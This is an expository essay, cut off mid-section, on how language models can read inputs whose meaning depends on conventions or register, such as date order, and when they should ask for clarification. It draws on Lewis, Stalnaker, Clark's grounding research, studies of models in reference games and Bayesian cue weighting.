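# How language models should read inputs whose meaning depends on a convention, and when they should ask

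## Conventions, registers and the inputs that depend on them

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Much of what people type into these systems has a definite meaning only to a reader who knows which convention the writer follows. A convention is a regular way that a group uses or reads an expression. Members follow it because each expects the others to, although a different one would have worked as well.

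A reader can know every word of an input and still misread it by assuming the wrong convention or register. Most British readers take the date 04/05/2026 to mean 4 May, and most Americans take it to mean 5 April. When a host offers a second helping and the guest says "no, please, I couldn't", in some households the guest means no. In others the guest is refusing out of politeness and will accept when the host offers again, as in the Persian etiquette of taarof. "How do I kill this process?" is a question about stopping a running program if a programmer asks it, and about office politics if it comes from a manager worn down by a purchasing procedure.

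### Lewis's account of convention

David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people do well only if their choices fit together, and there is more than one way for them to fit. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone give the example of a group that could meet equally well in Princeton or New Brunswick, but that won't meet if half of them go to each town.

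The date example has the same structure. Suppose a writer wants to tell a reader the date of an appointment, which is either 4 May or 5 April. The writer can put the day first or the month first, and the reader can take the first number as the day or as the month. Both get a payoff of 1 if the reader interprets the date correctly and 0 otherwise. In each cell below, the writer's payoff comes first.

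| | Reader takes the day first | Reader takes the month first |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer puts the day first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Writer puts the month first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If an appointment is on 4 May, a day-first writer gives the date as 04/05. A day-first reader reads this correctly, but a month-first reader takes it to mean 5 April. If the appointment is on 5 April, the same writer gives the date as 05/04, and the month-first reader arrives on 4 May. For both dates, the reader gets the right day only if they use the writer's convention.

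A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The top-left cell is one: a writer who switches to month first while the reader stays put drops from 1 to 0, and so does a reader who switches alone. The bottom-right cell is another, for the same reason. Neither of the remaining cells qualifies, since either player could gain by switching. (There is also an equilibrium in which both toss a fair coin. Each can then expect a payoff of one half, which is roughly the position of two people with no convention at all.)

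The two matching cells have the same payoffs, so swapping the labels "day" and "month" throughout would leave the numbers unchanged. Each player's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the other to do. A reader can't work out which date 04/05/2026 means from knowledge of the calendar alone, because reading the day first is correct only among people who write it first.

Lepore and Stone present Lewis's theory of meaning through a game with this same structure. In Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have worked equally well, provided Revere knew about it. On Lewis's view, a lantern's meaning is simply the expectations about when the sexton will hang it and what Revere will do on seeing it. Lepore and Stone find this too coarse to distinguish a lantern that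 means the British are coming by land from one that is an order to prepare the land defences. They say it also fails to distinguish "There's a bug on your back!" from "Swat the bug!", because people use both in the same circumstances and with the same result. Lewis thought that the systematic way in which sentences get their meanings from their parts would distinguish them.

The full definition is stricter than the table suggests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R in what the members of a population do in some recurring situation is a convention when the following things are true and are common knowledge among them:

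- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in about the same way;
- everyone wants general conformity to R, so long as all the others, or all but one, conform;
- everyone would want general conformity to some rival regularity, incompatible with R, if that were the one the others followed.

Something is common knowledge here if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions. The last condition captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary.

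Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's definition of convention, and two of their objections matter for interpreting messages. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Because they know of no alternative, by Lewis's definition they have no convention, which seems wrong. It seems equally wrong for the many people who have always written dates one way without suspecting that anyone does otherwise. An alternative has to exist, but the people who follow a convention need not know about it, so they will often fail to tell a reader which convention they are using. Margaret Gilbert argued that there might be a convention of sending thank-you notes after a dinner party even in a circle where hardly anyone still sends them. If she is right, a reader who knows that a group has a custom of polite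 refusal has learned little about whether a particular guest is following it.

Lewis revised the account in a 1975 paper, "Languages and Language", to cover beliefs as well as actions. The original definition required people to prefer conformity, but a person who reads a date forms a belief, and people do not ordinarily believe things because they would prefer to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the revised definition requires only that the expectation of conformity give each person a good reason to conform, and evidence for a belief counts as such a reason. Lewis then defined a population as using a language when its members have a convention, sustained by their interest in communicating, of being truthful in that language and trusting one another to be truthful in it.

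That definition allows a population to use several languages, because one such convention does not exclude another, and a single speaker can take part in many at once. An accountant in Toronto may write dates with the day first to a colleague in London and the month first to a client in Chicago, and may talk of killing processes with the software team and killing proposals with the board. None of these messages is labeled with its convention, so the accountant's readers have to work out which one applies. They usually do so from common ground, meaning what the parties to a conversation take for granted and assume the others do too.

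Some conventions belong to tiny populations. *Convention for One* argues, against most of the tradition, that one person can have conventions, since an earlier self often has to coordinate with a later one. One of its examples is a forgetful man who writes "CER" for cereal on his shopping lists. The paper concedes that convention is a vague category and that some of its cases are borderline. A model that receives the shopping list has the same difficulty interpreting "CER" whether or not the abbreviation counts as a convention.

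A contract may define "month" as thirty days, and a company glossary may define "customer" to exclude anyone on a free trial. These are stipulated meanings, which a document explicitly gives to words and which hold only inside that document. Lewis allowed people to set up conventions by agreement, so a glossary that a whole firm uses fits his account well enough. Lepore and Stone point out that the account fits less well when people coin a word or give an old one a new meaning for a single conversation, and don't expect to use it that way again. They call this coordination without convention. The reader's task is almost the same, but the evidence for the meaning is now in one text rather than in the habits of a group.

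*Meaningfulness, Conventions, and Rules* defends a rival to this whole approach, an older view inspired by Wittgenstein on which an expression has meaning because a rule governs its use, much as rules govern the pieces in a game. Its main argument is that people can deliberately misuse an expression while still using it with its meaning. A clerk who knowingly writes down a false date breaks a rule but is still writing a date. The paper argues that this can't be explained by a theory built on regularities, where using a word with its meaning amounts to trying to use it in the regular way. That may be a serious objection in the theory of meaning, but it makes little difference to a reader of 04/05/2026, who needs to know whether the day or the month comes first on either view.

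### Register

The word "kill" in the programmer's question belongs to a register, a variety of a language that people use for a particular purpose or in a particular situation, such as legal drafting or chat between friends. The linguist M. A. K. Halliday described these situations along three dimensions. Field is the subject under discussion, tenor is who the participants are and what their relationship is, and mode is the channel, such as a text message or a printed form. In *The Meaning of Sociolinguistic Register*, Stainton and Yu (2025) give an example in which the field is dogs, the tenor is a parent with a small child and the mode is a children's poem. "Bow wow" suits that situation better than "dog" or "canine".

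A change in field, tenor or mode alone can also change how a reader should take a sentence. Between the same colleagues in the same chat window, "How do I kill this process?" is about ending a program when the field is a frozen server, and about abolishing a procedure when the field is a procurement policy. Tenor affects "Oh, well done", which is praise from a teacher to a pupil but probably sarcasm between friends when one of them has dropped a tray. When the mode is an old telegram, the word "stop" marks the end of a sentence.

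Dialect depends on the speaker and stays more or less the same across situations, whereas people change register several times a day because it depends on what they are using language for. For this sort of reason, Sander (2022), in *Meaning without Content*, does not count pairs such as "lift" and "elevator" as differences of register, and compares them to French "chien" and English "dog". However, Stainton and Yu warn that some linguists also apply "register" to the speech of a social group, such as the argot of Toronto's police officers.

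The distinction determines which facts a reader needs. Date order depends mostly on the country, so the reader of 04/05/2026 needs to know where the writer is from. The meaning of the programmer's "kill" depends on the activity, so knowing the writer's country would not help. The guest's refusal depends on both, because it belongs to the manners of a particular group, whose members use it with hosts but not with waiters.

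Many differences of register do not affect a sentence's content. Sander's leading example is "dead" and "deceased". On Sander's criterion, two words differ in register if they make the same contribution to whether a sentence is true but suit different social contexts. (The match may not be perfect, since some speakers, as Stainton and Yu mention, would call a battery dead but never deceased.) Sander also shows, with an argument that Stainton and Yu take up, why the social part does not belong to the content. Suppose "the bow wow was snoring" meant that the dog was snoring and that the speaker was addressing a child. Then its denial, "the bow wow wasn't snoring", would be true whenever the speaker was addressing an adult, even if the dog was snoring, and nobody understands the denial that way.

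So a model that writes "dead" where a funeral director would write "deceased" makes an error of tone that leaves the facts unchanged, but a model that misreads 04/05 gets the day wrong. In the guest's case, the convention determines whether the guest is asking the host to stop offering or to carry on. The conventions that can badly mislead a reader are those like the last two, which change what someone has said or asked for. Words that affect only tone are still useful as cues. A cue is anything in the input or its setting that makes one convention more probable than another. For example, "contusion" and "bruise" describe the same injury, but a note that contains "contusion" probably comes from a clinician, and a clinician who calls a scan "unremarkable" means that it shows nothing worrying.

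### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

An input's reading is the meaning it has under a given convention. An input depends on a convention if changing the convention would change its reading. Readers may also be unsure what an input means for other reasons, which need different remedies.

An input is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. *Meaningfulness, Conventions, and Rules* gives the example "Bertrand went to the bank". In ordinary English, "bank" can mean a riverside or a financial institution, so a reader who knows the sentence is in ordinary English still needs information about what Bertrand did to choose between them. The date 04/05/2026 is also ambiguous to a reader who doesn't know whether the writer puts the day or the month first, but learning that convention is enough to settle which date is meant.

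"Book a table for Friday" is underspecified. It has one reading but omits information needed to act on it, such as the time and the number of guests. "Keep the summary short" is vague. It also has one reading, but no sharp line separates the summaries that satisfy it from those that do not. Eighty words would be short enough and three thousand would not, but even the person who asked might be unsure about some lengths in between. A question helps more with the first request because people generally know how many friends are coming to dinner, but may have no particular length in mind when they ask for a short summary. For the summary, a sensible assistant chooses a length itself.

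Ordinary messages mix all of these. "Remind me about the viewing on 04/05, a bit beforehand" contains a date that depends on a convention, a noun that could mean a film screening or a visit to a flat, and a vague phrase about timing. It also leaves open whether the reminder should come by email or by phone.

### How developers shape a model's reading, and what a model can do

The first stage of making a language model is pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjusts them until the network is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Americans, Britons, programmers and contract lawyers all wrote parts of that collection, so the network picks up traces of all their conventions, mostly without labels to distinguish them.

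The developer next fine-tunes the model on examples, continuing to adjust its parameters on a much smaller set of inputs, each paired with the kind of response the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses. A scoring procedure, which may rely on human judgements or an automatic check, rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Developers often mix or repeat these later stages.

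Once a model is in use, its developer or the company deploying it can still steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The system prompt adds to the text the model reads without changing the model's weights. A travel agency in Leeds could use it to state that customers write dates with the day first.

A developer may find that a model misapplies a convention, for example by reading every numerical date as month first or by answering a bank's customers in the slang of a gaming forum. One response is suppression, which means making the model avoid a word, style or reading in all contexts. The developer can filter examples of it out of the training data, penalise outputs that contain it, or forbid it in the system prompt. The alternative is conditional teaching, which means training the model to use the convention only under stated or inferable conditions.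 For dates, the training examples might pair the same string of digits with a London address in one case and a Chicago address in another, with different correct answers.

The payoff table gives a first idea of the drawbacks of suppression. A developer who removes the month-first reading has fixed the model in the left-hand column, where it does well with every day-first writer and fails with every other writer. Neither order is correct in itself, so the failures are not the writers' fault. Suppression may suit a clinic in Leeds whose patients nearly all write the day first, but it is a poor choice for an assistant with users on several continents. Conditional teaching is meant to succeed in both rows, but it works only if the inputs contain cues that the model can detect and training ties the behaviour to those cues rather than to something that happened to accompany them in the examples.

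Suppressing slang is easier to justify, because a customer asking about an overdraft loses nothing by getting a plain answer, although a novelist who wants dialogue for a teenage character does lose something. Slang in a reply also differs from date order because it concerns what the model writes, while date order concerns how the model interprets what other people write. A model that never writes a particular word may still understand it perfectly when a user types it, so results about writing do not automatically apply to reading.

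When the meaning of an input in a conversation is unclear, a model can guess, cover several readings, or ask. If a user asks about trains on 04/05/2026, the model can assume 4 May, list the trains for 4 May and 5 April separately, or ask a clarification question to find out which reading or missing detail the user intended. Guessing is quick but sometimes wrong. Covering both dates works for a timetable, but not when the model has to buy one ticket. Asking requires an extra turn from the user, and the question goes unanswered if the user has handed over the task and left.

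Bluntly asking the guest "Do you really mean that?" also puts them on the spot. Where polite refusal is customary, hosts already ask by offering again.

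## How people establish which convention is in force

People seldom announce which convention they are following, because they rely on common ground and keep making small checks that they share it. For example, a host who offers food a second time finds out whether the first refusal was just politeness, without asking what it meant.

### Common ground as a set of open possibilities

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave common ground its standard formal treatment in papers from the 1970s onwards. He defines it as the set of propositions that participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and take one another to accept. They can accept a proposition without believing it, which is why two people can argue about what Hamlet should have done. The context set, C, is the set of possible situations in which all those propositions are true. An assertion is a proposal to rule some of these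 situations out. If nobody objects, C shrinks to C ∩ p, where p is the set of situations in which the assertion is true.

*Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) gives the example of two people who agree that the day will be sunny but have not settled whether it will be warm enough for the beach. The context set then contains both warm and cold sunny days. When one of them says that it will be warm enough and the other agrees, the context set no longer contains the cold days.

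The rule works only if everyone knows which proposition p the speaker has expressed, and a reader of "the appointment is on 04/05" may not. Stalnaker's 1978 paper "Assertion" handles this problem by letting the situations differ in what the words mean as well as in the facts. For example, the reader may know that the appointment is on either 4 May or 5 April 2026, but not which date is correct or whether the writer puts the day or the month first.

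| Situation | Writer's convention | Date of the appointment | Is "04/05" correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day first | 4 May | Yes |
| 2 | Day first | 5 April | No |
| 3 | Month first | 4 May | No |
| 4 | Month first | 5 April | Yes |

The message rules out situations 2 and 3, so the context set shrinks from four situations to two even though the reader still doesn't know the convention. From here, anything that settles the date also settles the convention. 5 April 2026 is a Sunday. If both parties take it for granted that the clinic closes on Sundays, only situation 1 remains, and the reader has learned how this writer orders dates as well as when to turn up. (Bayesian models of how partners learn each other's meanings do the same thing with probabilities in place of crossing out.)

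A reader in Chicago who has never thought about day-first dates considers only situations 3 and 4, and so takes the message to mean 5 April. The writer in Leeds is certain the date is 4 May, and each assumes that the other agrees. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties take different things for granted.

Defects like this are easy to create because people presuppose their conventions and rarely state them. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a man who asks a woman how old the king of France is. He has not said that France has a king, but if she answers "65", he will conclude that she thinks so too. Linguists call it accommodation when a hearer accepts a presupposition without comment. Someone who writes 04/05 presupposes an order for the day and month, and a reader who replies "fine" appears to have accepted it.

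### Communal and personal common ground

Stalnaker's model describes how the context set changes once people accept an assertion, but it explains less about where their shared assumptions come from or how one person can tell that another has accepted something. The psychologist Herbert Clark spent much of his career studying both questions.

Clark distinguished two kinds of common ground. Communal common ground is what people share because they belong to the same group, such as a nation, a profession or a football club's fans. A clinician can describe a scan as "unremarkable" to another clinician they have never met and expect to be understood. Personal common ground comes from what two people have seen, done or said together. Two colleagues who once lost a day to a faulty printer can call any later disaster "another printer", and nobody else in the office will understand.

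Date order, technical jargon and the etiquette of refusal are mostly shared within communities, so a reader has to work out which communities the writer belongs to. People are good at this. In a 1987 study, Ellen Isaacs and Clark had pairs of people arrange postcards of New York City, which some of them knew and others didn't. Each partner could soon tell from the other's speech whether the other was a New Yorker. Those who knew the landmarks' names used them with fellow New Yorkers and switched to descriptions with newcomers, who learned some of the names during the task.

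Grounding is the term Clark and his colleagues used for establishing that someone has understood. In Clark and Edward Schaefer's 1989 account, one person presents an utterance and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, such as a nod, an "uh-huh", continued attention or a next remark that makes sense. They continue until they share the belief that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes, which Clark called the grounding criterion. That standard varies a good deal. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts air traffic control, where it may be perfect accuracy, with small talk in a checkout queue, where polite engagement is enough.

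An acceptance is much better evidence when it shows which reading the reader has chosen. "Great, see you on the Monday" does this, and takes no more effort to type than "04/05 works for me", which is compatible with both dates. If the reading is wrong, the writer can correct it in the next message. Such corrections are common in speech. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) cites a finding that people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

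### Agreeing on names

The best-known evidence for this account comes from an experiment that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986. The two students in each of eight pairs sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of twelve tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric pieces. The director had the figures in a set order and had to get the matcher to arrange theirs the same way. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

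Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the last round said only "the ice skater". Matchers helped make these names by offering alternatives, asking whether the figure was "kind of standing up", and signalling when a description was good enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that partners try to minimise their combined effort, so a director will often offer a rough description and let the matcher improve it.

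Susan Brennan and Clark showed in 1996 that such names persist after the reason for them has gone. When a set of pictures contained several shoes, partners had to call one of them something like "the penny loafer". When a later set contained only one shoe, they tended to keep saying "penny loafer", even though "the shoe" would have been enough. They did this more often if they had used the name many times, and less often if they had a new partner. Brennan and Clark called these conceptual pacts, meaning temporary agreements between particular partners about how to think of an object and what to call it.

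A pact is like one of Lewis's conventions because another name would have worked just as well. But a pact holds only between two people and may last only ten minutes, so it is close to what Lepore and Stone call coordination without convention.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether partners were simply choosing the obvious name for each shape, using recordings of 42 human pairs playing a similar game. They built artificial pairs by splicing together rounds from two different conversations about the same shape at about the same stage. If the shape determined the name, the spliced partners should have shared vocabulary nearly as often as real ones. The 21 spliced pairs shared only 14 expressions, while the real pairs shared 703. The real conversations supplied far more material, but the gap remained when the researchers compared them turn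 by turn. An outsider who knows English perfectly will therefore often lack what they need to follow two people who have been working together for an hour.

### Marking play, fiction and irony

While a pact changes the name of one thing, other agreements change how people should interpret everything that happens for a while. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson began thinking about this after watching young monkeys play-fight at a San Francisco zoo in 1952. Their nips looked like bites, but the monkeys did not respond to them as bites, so they must have been exchanging some signal that meant "this is play". In a 1955 essay, Bateson used the word "frame" for the context that such a signal creates. Within the frame, a nip stands for a bite but does not mean what a bite would mean.

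In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman called the change from fighting to play-fighting "keying", by analogy with music. In keying, people take an activity that already makes sense, such as a quarrel, a wedding or a surgical operation, and do something patterned on it that everyone involved understands to be something else. Examples include rehearsals, demonstrations, ceremonies and make-believe. Participants usually mark where the keying begins and ends, as theatres do with a curtain. Irony often lasts only one sentence, so the marker has to be in the sentence itself or in the speaker's face and voice, as when a child stretches the vowel to say that dinner was "sooo tasty".

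The hard case is a joke whose marker the hearer misses. Suppose an engineer messages a new colleague, "Sure, just delete the backups, what could go wrong", and the colleague deletes them. In the terms of speech-act theory, which Abbaschian draws on, the colleague understood the words but misidentified the act the engineer was performing. In Stalnaker's terms, the context was defective because the engineer assumed nobody would delete anything and the colleague didn't share that assumption. Goffman would say that the engineer had keyed the instruction as a joke and the colleague took it literally.

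People tend to overestimate how clearly their messages show whether they are being sarcastic or serious. In an experiment that Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported in 2005, people sent each other sarcastic and serious statements by voice or email. Senders expected their partners to tell which was which about 78% of the time. Listeners were right 73% of the time, but email readers were right only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

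The usual check may also fail. If the colleague answers "Will do!", the engineer will probably think the colleague is joining in the joke. A deadpan reply fits both a joking and a serious reading, so it satisfies the engineer without showing which one the colleague took, and nobody discovers the mistake until someone needs the backups.

Requiring a marker for jokes would not solve the problem. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an actor whose part calls for shouting "Fire! I mean it!" and who then sees a real fire in the theatre. The audience can take any sign of seriousness the actor uses as part of the play. People can use any marker of joking or sincerity as part of a joke, so a marker is a cue to what they mean but cannot guarantee it. The theory of frames explains how the misunderstanding between the engineer and the colleague arose, but the grounding criterion is a better guide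 to what the colleague should have done. Under that criterion, the colleague needed much stronger evidence than one message with no smiley, because deleting backups is hard to undo.

### Does common ground require the impossible?

In 1981, Clark himself, with Catherine Marshall, described the best-known difficulty for theories of this kind. Suppose Maya, who is British, writes 04/05 to Tom, who is American. Tom knows that Maya normally puts the day first, so he reads 4 May. But Maya may know that Tom is American and have switched to his order, in which case she means 5 April. Or she may expect Tom to allow for her being British, in which case she would not have switched. Each further layer of "she knows that he knows" can reverse the right reading. Maya and Tom seem to need infinitely many layers to be sure of the date, but nobody can check infinitely many things in the second or so it takes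 to read a message.

Clark and Marshall replied that people don't check the layers one at a time. They look for a single event or fact that supports all of them. If Maya once wrote "I put the day first, by the way" and Tom answered "Noted", both took part in the exchange and each knows that the other did. Every further layer follows from that. Sitting at the same table with the same candle in view also supports all the layers, as does knowing that both people belong to the same profession. Lewis had given a similar answer in *Convention*.

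This reply depends on assumptions that can be wrong. Tom may have typed "Noted" without reading, or forgotten the exchange by spring. But people only need to understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and they can correct mistakes later, so a reasonable belief that something is common ground is usually sufficient. The regress is a serious problem for theories that require people to be certain of what they share, but much less so for a theory in which they keep checking.

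Boaz Keysar objects that listeners may not consult common ground first, even when they have it. Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr published an experiment in 2003 in which participants moved objects around a grid on a director's instructions. Before the game, each participant hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag, and knew that the director did not know what was inside. The grid also held a cassette tape that both could see, so "move the tape" could only mean the cassette. Yet 71% of participants tried to move the bag at least once in four opportunities, and 46% did so at least half the time. Keysar took this as a sign that people interpret from their own point of view and then correct themselves, if they remember to. Similarly, an American who knows that Maya is British may still read the date in her message as April at first.

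Later experiments weakened the claim but did not refute it. Joy Hanna and colleagues tracked listeners' eyes in 2003 and found that listeners favoured objects visible to both partners from very early on, although objects only they could see still drew some of their attention. Robert Hawkins and colleagues argued in 2021 that Keysar's directors were unusually unhelpful because they followed a script. Speakers without a script give fuller descriptions when they know a listener can see things they can't, and listeners make fewer mistakes as a result.

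Conceptual pacts are further evidence against the view that people at first interpret everything from their own viewpoint. Listeners are slower to find an object when a partner abandons the name the two have agreed on, and *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes this interference as specific to the partner. If people did start from their own viewpoint, a new name should cause the same delay whoever used it. Hadas Shintel and Keysar replied in 2007 that listeners may expect each person to be consistent, which requires no agreement. The evidence as a whole fits a middle position, in which common ground influences interpretation early but competes with whatever else the listener knows. First readings can therefore be wrong even between people who share a great deal, which makes checking more important.

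### When one party is a model

Pretraining gives a language model a vast amount of communal knowledge, but the model may have little evidence of which communities a stranger belongs to. Its personal common ground with a user is limited to what is in its context window (the text it can process at once) and any notes the developer's software has saved from earlier conversations.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that the prompt, the text a user types in, has to serve as both the user's contribution to the conversation and a substitute for the shared background that two people would have built up. Users therefore write things like "assume you are a historian" and specify the audience. If they leave these details out, the model defaults to whatever its training made most likely. For example, a request for advice about a "work conflict" that does not mention the industry may get an answer that mixes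 the norms of corporations, universities and gig work. Sterken and Kirkpatrick liken this to context collapse, which happens when media such as television or social networks merge audiences that a speaker used to address separately.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick propose eleven requirements for a model that converses as people do. Such a model should, among other things, keep track of the common ground, infer or ask about the intended audience and register, point out when a conversation has broken down, and let users inspect what it has assumed. The list is good, but they support their claim that present designs may be fundamentally unable to meet it mostly with invented examples, some of which are out of date. For instance, they write that no one can persuade a model to be sarcastic without circumventing its safeguards, but ordinary assistants will be sarcastic on request.

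*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 used three kinds of grounding act: clarification questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements. The study took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version from the preceding conversation. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts. GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one than the human turns they replaced. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3% of turns, and GPT-3.5 never did.

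Preference training may be part of the cause. Developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the one a judge preferred. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model this way, its use of grounding acts matched people's less closely as training went on. In the data they used, questions appeared in 14% of the preferred answers and 18% of the rejected ones. Like the 77.5% figure, these findings are about what models write rather than how they read.

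The figure also comes from a 2023 model whose replies no real user saw. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a low rate of clarification is not a fault in itself.

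Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as people playing the assistant did. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Extra material can cover several readings of a request at once, but the user then has to find the right one. After a user had corrected or restated a request, the chance that they would do so again in their next turn was 30%, up from a starting rate of 12%.

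The models in these logs also acknowledged many requests, often by repeating them back. This is weak evidence of understanding, and it may have a drawback. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that users may put less effort into checking an answer, even a wrong one, when the system appears to have grounded their request.

Experiments from 2026 tested newer models on versions of the tangram task. In one, Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play, and the pairs identified the right shape in 95% of rounds. Human pairs cut the number of content words in their descriptions to about 30% of the starting level, while the GPT-5 pairs stayed at about 90%. Humans arrived at names like "the batman", but GPT-5 kept using descriptions like "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle". Spliced pairs, which combined agents from different games, shared as much vocabulary as real pairs,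 so little of the overlap came from the partners' history together. The agents were not asked to be brief, which may explain the length of their descriptions but not why a partner's wording made so little difference.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the 1986 design with pictures of baskets, using GPT-5.2 as director, matcher or both. Over four rounds, human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%, while pairs of models fell from 92% to 77%. Pairs with a model directing a human did worst, losing about 15 percentage points a round. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick. In a handful of extra games with reasoning on, pairs of models still gave long descriptions but scored between 83% and 100% in every round, so the earlier decline may have come from switching reasoning off. Zeng and colleagues also summarise a tangram study by Jones and colleagues,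 in which pairs of models and pairs of humans both became more accurate with practice, but mixed pairs performed poorly.

These studies test models mainly as speakers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions but did not shorten their own. Following a conversation between other people is harder than following a partner. Michael Schober and Clark showed in 1989 that people who overhear a matching game do worse than the matcher, even though they hear every word, because they can't interrupt to check. Zeng and colleagues report that models given transcripts of such games did worse still and did not improve from one round to the next. A model given a pasted email thread is in much the same position as an overhearer.

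When a model does not adapt, people may adapt instead. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles by text with GPT-4.1, an older model. The software gave each piece an identification number that only the model could see at first. The model mentioned the numbers in its replies, and some people began using them in instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0", which meant they had to remember which piece was which. The model was less reliable at adopting people's corrections. One person had to tell it to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees, and in the next puzzle it placed the same piece the old way round and needed the same instruction again.

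## Inferring the convention from cues

A reader often has to settle on a reading before there is any chance to check it with the writer. The choice then rests on cues, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh them:

P(convention | words, cues) ∝ P(words, cues | convention) × P(convention)

P(convention) is the prior, the probability the reader gives to a convention before looking at the message. P(words, cues | convention) is the likelihood, the probability of this message in this setting if the writer follows that convention. The reader multiplies the two for each candidate convention, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 (∝ means "is proportional to"). This gives the posterior, the probability of each convention given everything the reader has seen.

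### A flat booked from 04/05/2026

Suppose a message says "I've booked the flat from 04/05/2026", and 40% of the people who write to this address put the day first. Suppose also that day-first writers call an apartment a "flat" with probability 0.9, and month-first writers, most of them American, do so with probability 0.1. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Prior | Probability of "flat" | Product | Posterior |
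|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day first** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36/0.42 ≈ 0.86 |
| **Month first** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06/0.42 ≈ 0.14 |

Most writers to this address put the month first, but one word has made 4 May the more likely date. The digits themselves gave no evidence for either convention, because "04/05" is equally probable under both if the booking is as likely to start on 5 April as on 4 May. If the message arrives on 20 April, the digits also favour 4 May, because few people announce a booking that began two weeks earlier.

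There is no thirteenth month, so the likelihood of 13/05/2026 under the month-first convention is zero and the posterior for day first is 1, whatever the prior and whether or not the writer says "flat". (A cautious reader would use a tiny number instead of zero, to allow for typing errors.) Similarly, 05/13/2026 would show that the writer puts the month first despite saying "flat".

A date with a day after the twelfth shows whether the writer puts the day or the month first, which also settles how to read their other dates. In 2026, 221 of the 365 days fall after the twelfth of the month, so a date picked at random reveals the order about 61% of the time. If a thread contains three unrelated dates, the chance that none of them reveals it is only about 6%. A model with access to the thread should therefore check it for such a date before relying on vocabulary.

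Readers can easily count related cues twice. If the message also mentions "the lift", and "lift" has the same probabilities as "flat", multiplying again raises the posterior to 0.98. That would be correct only if the two words were independent given the writer's date order. They aren't, because people who say one mostly say the other, so the second word should raise the posterior only a little above 0.86.

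People infer conventions from cues when they listen. Cai, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, played people 22 words such as "bonnet", which usually means part of a car in Britain and a hat in America, and asked for the first thing that came to mind. American meanings made up 58% of the responses to an American voice and 48% of the responses to a British one. The effect was reliable among the British participants but not among the Americans, nearly half of whom said they encountered British English less than once a month and so may not have known the British meanings.

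In a later experiment, Cai and colleagues blended British and American recordings to produce words with a neutral accent. British listeners interpreted these words much as they did the accented words around them. They had apparently worked out where the speaker came from and applied that to everything the speaker said, just as the reader above infers the order of the digits from "flat".

### Reasoning about the speaker's choice of words

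Bayes' rule takes the likelihoods as given. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, derives them from the assumption that speakers choose words to be understood. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with a scene containing a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of these objects using only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

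The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who knows only which words are true of which objects. This listener considers the two blue objects equally likely after hearing "blue", but is certain that "circle" refers to the blue circle.

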